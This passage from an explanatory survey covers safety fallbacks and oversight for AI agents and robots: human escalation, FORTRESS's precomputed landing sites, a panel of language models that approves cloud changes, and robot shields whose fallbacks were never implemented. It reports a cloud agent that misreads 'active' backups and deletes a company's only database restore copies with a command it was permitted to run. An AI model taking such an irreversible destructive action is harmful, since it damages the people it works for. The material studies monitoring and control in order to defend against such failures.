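Some agents can hand the decision to a person instead. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes an assistant that drafts replies to hospital patients. If the safety check is too uncertain, the assistant must say that it doesn't know or pass the case to a clinician. The paper's sample policy blocks actions judged unsafe and separately sends uncertain ones for review, so reviewers can tell the two apart. The hospital still needs enough clinicians to answer, or it will have the same kind of queue as Waymo's remote assistants.

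### Preparing a fallback before the alarm

Large models can recognise dangers that no engineer listed, but they may take several seconds to answer. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, a system for robots that runs the slow models before an emergency.

The designers supply general ideas for a fallback, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone. During normal flight, a model that handles images and text marks suitable places in the camera image, and the software stores their coordinates. Another model lists possible types of failure, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

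FORTRESS then compares a description of the objects near a location with each kind of failure. It uses an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. FORTRESS treats the location as unsafe if its description is closer to one of these failures than nearly all descriptions from past safe operation were. This method can detect dangerous combinations, such as a person on a ladder, which is close to "worker injury" even though a person and a ladder are each acceptable.

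When a separate monitor raises the alarm, a planner looks for a path to a stored location that avoids both obstacles and unsafe areas. If it finds none, it tries the next location. Ganai and colleagues measured the time for each step on a drone:

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find landing places | in advance | 5.8 s |
| List kinds of failure | in advance | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
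| Set the thresholds | in advance | 3.9 or 5.4 s, depending on the model |
| Check a description | after the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | after the alarm | 1.3 s |

A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers more than 6 metres while the planner runs, so it needs something safe to do in the meantime. Pek and Althoff's car stores a complete, verified escape manoeuvre, whereas FORTRESS stores only destinations, so there may be no safe path to any of them when the alarm is triggered. FORTRESS would still need an emergency action for that case.

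The researchers tested how well FORTRESS distinguishes safe scenes from unsafe ones, using invented descriptions for boats and road vehicles and real data from a walking robot in a room under construction. They compared it with asking a language model directly. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: the safe scenes it classifies correctly and the unsafe scenes it classifies correctly.

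| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Asking o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The best version of FORTRESS had the highest score in every column, but it used a different embedding model each time. Designers have to choose an embedding model before they know which will work best, and none of the three beat o3-mini on all the data. Even a score of 0.90 means that the error rates for safe and unsafe scenes add up to 20%. FORTRESS has a clearer advantage in speed.

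FORTRESS sets its thresholds from safe examples, which limits false alarms but not missed dangers. Ray's method uses violations, so it limits missed dangers instead of false alarms. FORTRESS's choice makes sense because robot developers have many records of safe operation and few of accidents, but it leaves the rate of missed dangers, the more important error, uncontrolled.

Ganai and colleagues compared FORTRESS with two earlier methods, AESOP and Safe-Lang, on planning a drone's landing on a roof in a simulated city. AESOP's fallback stage doesn't avoid areas that are dangerous because of what they contain. Safe-Lang avoids objects that a vision model marks as unsafe. FORTRESS produced safe, successful plans more often, even though the other two were given its method for finding landing places. The researchers also ran FORTRESS on a real drone, with a motion-capture system supplying the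 drone's position. FORTRESS can't yet plan a merge into moving traffic because its stored destinations have to stay still.

### Approval by a panel of models

Agents that manage cloud computing can do great damage with commands they are allowed to give. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space and finds a folder of "active" backups. The agent takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and deletes the folder, using a correctly written command that it has permission to run. The folder held the only copies from which the company could restore its database.

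In He and Yu's design, the agent can't make the change itself. It submits the proposed change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards and a record of the evidence it used. A panel of language models reviews the proposal. The reviewers have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and can't change anything. A gate carries out the change only if:

- the reviewers are the ones that the selection rule requires, and their past errors don't coincide too often
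- the approvals, weighted by each reviewer's record and confidence, reach a threshold
- no reviewer in a critical role objects with high confidence
- every vote carries a valid signature and refers to this exact proposal, evidence and system state.

Riskier changes need a larger panel and a higher threshold. The risk score depends mainly on the worst single aspect of the change, so an irreversible deletion scores high even if it affects only one disk. Missing evidence raises the score further.

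He and Yu tested the design on invented changes to cloud systems. The results below are for 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, each tried five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing agent reviews itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes a day, of which ten are unsafe. At these rates, self-review would approve nearly two unsafe changes a day, while the full design would approve about one unsafe change a month and reject about 31 safe changes a day.

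The panel of copies did no better than self-review, as Knight and Leveson's experiment on coincident failures would suggest. The full design approved 6.9% of unsafe changes without the diversity rules and 3.7% without vetoes. When He and Yu simulated reviewers whose errors coincided completely, the figure rose to 8.4%.

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials, but those trials cover only 120 different unsafe changes. By the 3/n rule, even zero approvals in 120 independent cases would show only that the rate was below 2.5%. He and Yu also generated the cases from templates, which may leave out the unusual combinations that cause real outages.

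The paper proves that no change takes effect without valid votes from the right panel, provided that the gate controls every route to the system and nobody has stolen its keys. It does not prove that an approved change is safe. The panel's error rate is an estimate that applies only to changes like those in the test, and operators have to measure it again whenever a model or its instructions change. The proof for the lane-change supervisor, by contrast, covers every input its model allows.

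An ordinary program should check any condition that can be written exactly, such as "at least one usable backup remains". The panel is useful for judgements that nobody can turn into a rule. Median review times ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on risk, which is acceptable for most cloud maintenance but much too slow for steering a car. Rejecting an action leaves the system as it was, which is usually safe, but not if the agent was trying to repair an outage.

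### Fallbacks that exist only in the design

A supervisor's design can include a fallback that nobody has programmed. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that learns and updates its skills. In the design, the system can respond to a failed skill by retrying it, switching to an alternative or aborting safely. The researchers report that the released code simply calls the skill and includes none of these responses. The design also has a language model rewrite failing skills, but nobody implemented this either.

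The system's shield removed 98% to 100% of safety violations on five of six simulated tasks, mostly by preventing the robot from moving. The developers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the work area, and the software widened it by 8 centimetres on every side. Whenever the arm was inside the widened zone, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros. This happened for 75% to 100% of commands, and the robot completed no task with the shield on.

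The zero success rate is weak evidence, because five tasks had no successes without the shield and the sixth had only one in 50 attempts. The share of discarded commands is much stronger evidence. The original evaluation didn't record task success, so a shield that disabled the robot received a nearly perfect score.

In that evaluation, the program also failed to pass the arm's position to the shield, which therefore used zero for every coordinate. That point lay inside the forbidden zone, so the shield would have blocked every command wherever the arm was.

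Qin and colleagues suggest two tests that would have caught these faults. One checks that the shield allows a movement known to be safe, and the other checks that the shield receives the robot's true position. Developers should also trigger every fallback deliberately before they rely on it. For a robot, they can make a skill crash or run too long, then confirm that the alternative starts. For an agent that uses tools, they can disconnect the judge, prevent a panel from forming, or leave a request to a human reviewer unanswered.
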